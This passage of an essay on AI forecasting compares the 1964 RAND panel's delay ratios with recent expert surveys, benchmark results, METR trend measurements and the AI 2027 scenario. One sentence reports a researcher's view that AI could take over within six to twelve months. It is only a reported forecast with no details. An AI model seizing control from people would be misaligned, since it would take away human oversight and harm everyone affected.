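Transformative AI differs from AGI because it is defined by its effects on the world. The panel rated those effects on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as the Industrial Revolution, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. In 2026 the average expert gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, up from 32 per cent the previous summer. The panel's answers about AGI imply only about a 20 per cent chance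 of it by 2039. Some of the difference arises because the institute averaged one set of answers and took the median of the other. But some experts evidently think AI could change the world that much before it can do nearly all office work.

### The old errors applied to current dates

Suppose that present forecasters are as far off as RAND's automation panel was. Of the panel's sixteen datable items, eleven have arrived, with delay ratios from 0.6 to 5.2, and five have not. Across all sixteen, the lower quartile of the delay ratio is about 1.3 and the median is between 2 and 3. The median can't be narrowed further because two of the items that have not arrived, the universal language and the link between brain and computer, are not yet late enough to be certain of falling in the later half.

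The adjusted date is the date of the forecast plus the ratio times the forecast's horizon. The expert panel answered in 2026 and named 2050, a horizon of 24 years, so a ratio of 2 gives 2026 + 2 × 24 = 2074. The last column of the table does the same for the end of 2027, the latest date that fits the forecast of Lifland and colleagues. That date was about thirteen and a half months away when they published.

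Steady hardware trends are a second reference class. A forecaster who extended the memory-chip trend in 1975 would have predicted the 1985 chip for 1983 or 1986, depending on the trend chosen, so the ratio of actual to forecast time would be 1.3 or 0.9. Turn expected at least a tenfold improvement in a decade, and memory achieved that in about five and a half years, a ratio of 0.6.

| Past cases | Delay ratio | Panel's 2050 becomes | End of 2027 becomes |
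|---|---|---|---|
| 1964: earliest arrival | 0.6 | 2040 | Summer 2027 |
| 1964: lower quartile | About 1.3 | 2057 | Spring 2028 |
| 1964: median | 2 to 3 | 2074–2098 | Early 2029 to spring 2030 |
| 1964: latest arrival so far | 5.2 | 2151 | Autumn 2032 |
| 1964: not yet arrived | 5 items of 16 | No date | No date |
| Steady hardware trends | 0.6 to 1.3 | 2040–2057 | Summer 2027 to spring 2028 |

The experts' range, from a 25 per cent chance by 2039 to a 75 per cent chance by 2065, easily contains the hardware results but not the median result for 1964. Its ends are 13 and 39 years away, or 0.5 and 1.6 times the distance to the experts' median date. The typical range in 1964 ran from about 0.7 to 1.7 times the distance to its own median, and at least nine of the sixteen items came later than that. The comparison is loose because the 2026 range expresses a typical expert's own uncertainty,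 while the 1964 range measures disagreement between experts. Still, present experts seem to allow for roughly as much error as the 1964 panel's answers suggested, which was too little.

The panel's 20 per cent chance of no AGI before 2100 also looks slightly low on this record. The year 2100 is 3.1 times as far away as 2050. Of the sixteen items from 1964, between four and nine (25 to 56 per cent) had not arrived, or will not have arrived, by 3.1 times their forecast horizon.

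The same calculation moves the forecast for 2027 much less. Even the worst ratio among the items that arrived would delay it only to 2032, so the choice of starting forecast matters more than the choice of ratio. But the 1964 ratios come from forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, and nobody knows whether they apply to a forecast one year ahead. DARPA met its land vehicle goals for the first four years on time or about a year late because its engineers already had a method that roughly worked. A forecast for next year is that reliable only if nothing essential is missing.

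The hardware class makes trend extrapolation look more reliable than it is, because memory chips are known for improving steadily for decades. A forecaster who extended the trend in aircraft speed in the 1960s would have predicted speeds that aircraft still haven't reached.

The panel's median of 24 years may also be less informative than it seems. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted 15 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala could not distinguish the experts' predictions from the non-experts', or from older predictions that had already failed. RAND's panel typically answered about 20 years. The 2023 researchers and the 2026 panel both gave medians 24 years away, which is also within the range that Muehlhauser thinks people choose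 when they have no real idea.

His complaint that a few circles of enthusiasts dominate such collections applies to this database too, so it is a poor sample of what the whole field believed. Present experts' forecasts also vary. When the same organisers surveyed researchers in 2022, the median forecast was 2060, 38 years away. A year later it was 2047.

### Recent forecasts, mostly too slow

Scores for short-range forecasts are now available, and most of the errors run in the opposite direction from those in the 1964 forecasts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped score a survey in which 421 people forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. The organisers recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. Half the respondents expected machines to be better than people at every task by 2030, so the group expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else.

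| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning problems, where 1 is a human expert's score | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software faults fixed | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: professional hacking puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
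| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents forecast the results of the ability tests well. They were badly wrong about revenue, partly because the survey quoted an OpenAI figure that was several months old. The correct starting total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct total would have given only $19.2 billion. They were also surprised when OpenAI raised its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological or chemical weapons. The median respondent had given that change a 30 per cent chance.

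People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast AI test scores about as accurately as people who expected such machines later. Accuracy on one year's scores does not show whose long-range forecast is better, because someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think the tests are a poor guide to other work.

Forecasts made since have mostly been too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of forecasts, including those he made as a member of the expert panel. In 2025 the median panellist expected AI to reach 75 per cent on FrontierMath by 2030, and the public expected 50 per cent. AI had reached 94 per cent by September 2026, which gives the experts a delay ratio of at most about 0.3. Todd was more optimistic than most panellists, forecasting 32 per cent for the end of 2026, but AI reached 40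 per cent a year earlier.

Todd attributed part of his error to thinking in percentage points. If a score doubles at regular intervals, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent represents as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. He had also set his forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster one continued. Turn's forecast for memory chips had fallen short for a similar reason.

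The largest error was in mathematics. In *Wave 2* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute listed these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. The round ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, and 277 experts took part. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance by 2040. A quarter gave more than 81 per cent, and another quarter gave less than 30.

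In September 2026, about a year after the survey, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. The 60 per cent forecast is consistent with this, but the timing it implied was poor. If the chance were the same in each of the roughly fifteen years to the end of 2040, 60 per cent overall would mean about 6 per cent a year. Experts who expected the chance to grow as AI improved must have given the first year even less. Todd had given 7 per cent by December 2027.

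A larger group, of more than 1,000 AI researchers, had been much further off. In December 2024 their median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. AI did so in less than two years instead of about thirty, a delay ratio of 0.06, which is a tenth of the lowest ratio in the 1964 table. No forecast in the Cold War record was too cautious by as wide a margin.

The wording of a forecast still affects whether it is scored as correct. The forecasting site Metaculus (2024) asked when an AI system "operating independently" would solve one of the seven and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. In mid-2026 its 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035 and about a one-in-four chance of it happening before 2030. Journals take months or years to publish long proofs, so this event will come later than the one the expert panel forecast, just as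 the grammatical translator came decades after SYSTRAN.

The people who expected the fastest progress have been too early, but not by much. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, and in July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75 per cent. If sustained throughout, those paces would give delay ratios of 1.5 and 1.3. Even this scenario underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

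Todd judged that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and that events they expected within six months took six to eighteen. The actual times were therefore one to three times the forecast, which overlaps the 1964 range. Like Westmoreland and DARPA's managers, company leaders are the forecasters with the most to gain from predicting an early date.

### What kind of case is this?

Whether the old delays should apply to present forecasts depends on what caused them. Translation, medical diagnosis and the IQ test all came very late, and all three eventually came from one method, neural networks trained on large collections of data. They were in effect a single long delay, because they all depended on an idea whose arrival nobody on RAND's panel could have dated. If AI now has the method it needs, multiplying the time to a currently forecast event by 2 or 3 would count that delay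 a second time.

The five missing items, which include household robots and a universal language, support this argument because they all depend on the body, on physical work or on how societies organise themselves. Every item on the list that only required a machine to answer questions has come true. The expert panel's definition of AGI leaves out physical tasks, so its forecast is more like the items on the 1964 list that have come true.

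But early AI researchers also believed they had found the method, as Simon did once his programs could prove theorems. Proving theorems is unusual work, because anyone with enough patience, or a computer, can check the result, and most jobs offer no such test. A sceptic could therefore call the results of 2026 another first step of the kind Dreyfus described. That comparison is strained, because the Logic Theorist could only prove theorems, while current models also translate, write software and advise on medical symptoms.

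People have found it hard to judge such a period while living through it. After closely studying the early optimists and their critics, Muehlhauser guessed that Dreyfus's critique would have persuaded him at the time, but he was not confident.

Forecasters now also have measurements, which the 1964 panel lacked. The research organisation METR measures AI by how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks it can complete. In April 2026 the best model could do tasks of an hour and a half with 80 per cent success. The expert panel expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Mullins found that trends predict dates better than expert opinion does, as did Fye and colleagues, so these measurements are an improvement on the methods of 1964.

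A trend line still predicts only a level of performance, as Martino's did for lamps, and someone has to decide which level amounts to the event. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shows how much a forecast can depend on that decision. The paper forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 for two reasons. The length of tasks AI could complete seemed to be doubling every four months rather than every five and a half, and he cut the task length he thought necessary from three years of work to one because a new model had impressed him.

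Lowering the threshold from three years to one removes log₂3, or about 1.6, doublings. At four months each, that accounts for about six months of the roughly eighteen-month shift, or less if the doublings speed up. So up to a third of the change came from a judgement that could not be read off a graph. That judgement may well be right, but it is the kind RAND's experts were making.

In November the group revised its dates again, mostly because of a single report. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up came from AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had multiplied the rate of progress by about 1.7 (2^0.8, since speed-ups multiply). Less than three months earlier, their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive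 assumptions, so they had put too little probability on early dates.

They then extrapolated several measures, including the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs and how much more work its staff think they get done with AI, and got dates from early 2027 to mid-2028. This close agreement is less reassuring than it looks because several of the measures come from the same company and some are staff estimates. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere between a factor of 1.3 and 3.

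Other forecasters changed their forecasts in response to the same news, and Mowshowitz (2026) collected their reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics. Sackman warned in the 1970s that experts who see one another's answers converge whether or not they have learned anything. Forecasters who rely on the same report may have learned something from it, but if the report is wrong, they will all be wrong.

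The expert panel shows less of this convergence. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between panellists, and the other half from each panellist's own uncertainty. But computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers gave similar answers on average, and superforecasters mostly agreed with them. Despite this agreement, all of these groups underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics.

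The old pattern seems most likely to return in adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan, who also co-wrote the panel study, and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades as people and firms adapted to them. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. On this view, the reference class is earlier general-purpose technologies, and a machine's abilities are a poor guide to when the economy will change. RAND's panel overlooked this when it forecast mass unemployment among office workers.

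In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster interviewed made the same point about driverless cars. He compared AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. He expected driverless cars to take nearly the whole market eventually, but thought that even 7 per cent of trips by 2027 was too high because companies have to expand city by city and satisfy one regulator after another. The median expert expected driverless cars to make 20 per cent of American ride-hailing trips by 2030.

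People were using AI for about 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4 per cent that most forecasters had expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning at an annual rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd notes, however, that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, and that most forecasters predicted this correctly. The GDP and employment results bear most directly on forecasts of transformative AI, because those forecasts concern the whole economy.

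Defenders of the fast dates answer the adoption argument by saying that AI companies can use their own systems without waiting for city regulators or cautious customers. The superhuman researcher of Lifland and colleagues would work inside one of these companies. If AI research sped up enough, the resulting systems might also remove some obstacles elsewhere, for example by designing better robots. But robots, power stations and factories still take time to build.

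The dispute over reference classes might matter less if more of the current forecasts were easy to score. Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, an annual survey by an investor, predicted "AGI 2027" in October 2026. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to score that prediction, points out that the report does not define AGI. The report also graded its ten predictions from the year before and found two right, five partly right and three wrong. It counted a prediction as right only if every condition had come true, a stricter rule than Kott and Perconti's, and the predictions covered only one year. With half marks for partial successes, it scores 45 per cent. The superhuman AI researcher is defined, but the definition depends on a choice between two teams that no company will have to make, so scorers at the end of 2027 may still disagree about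 whether it has arrived.
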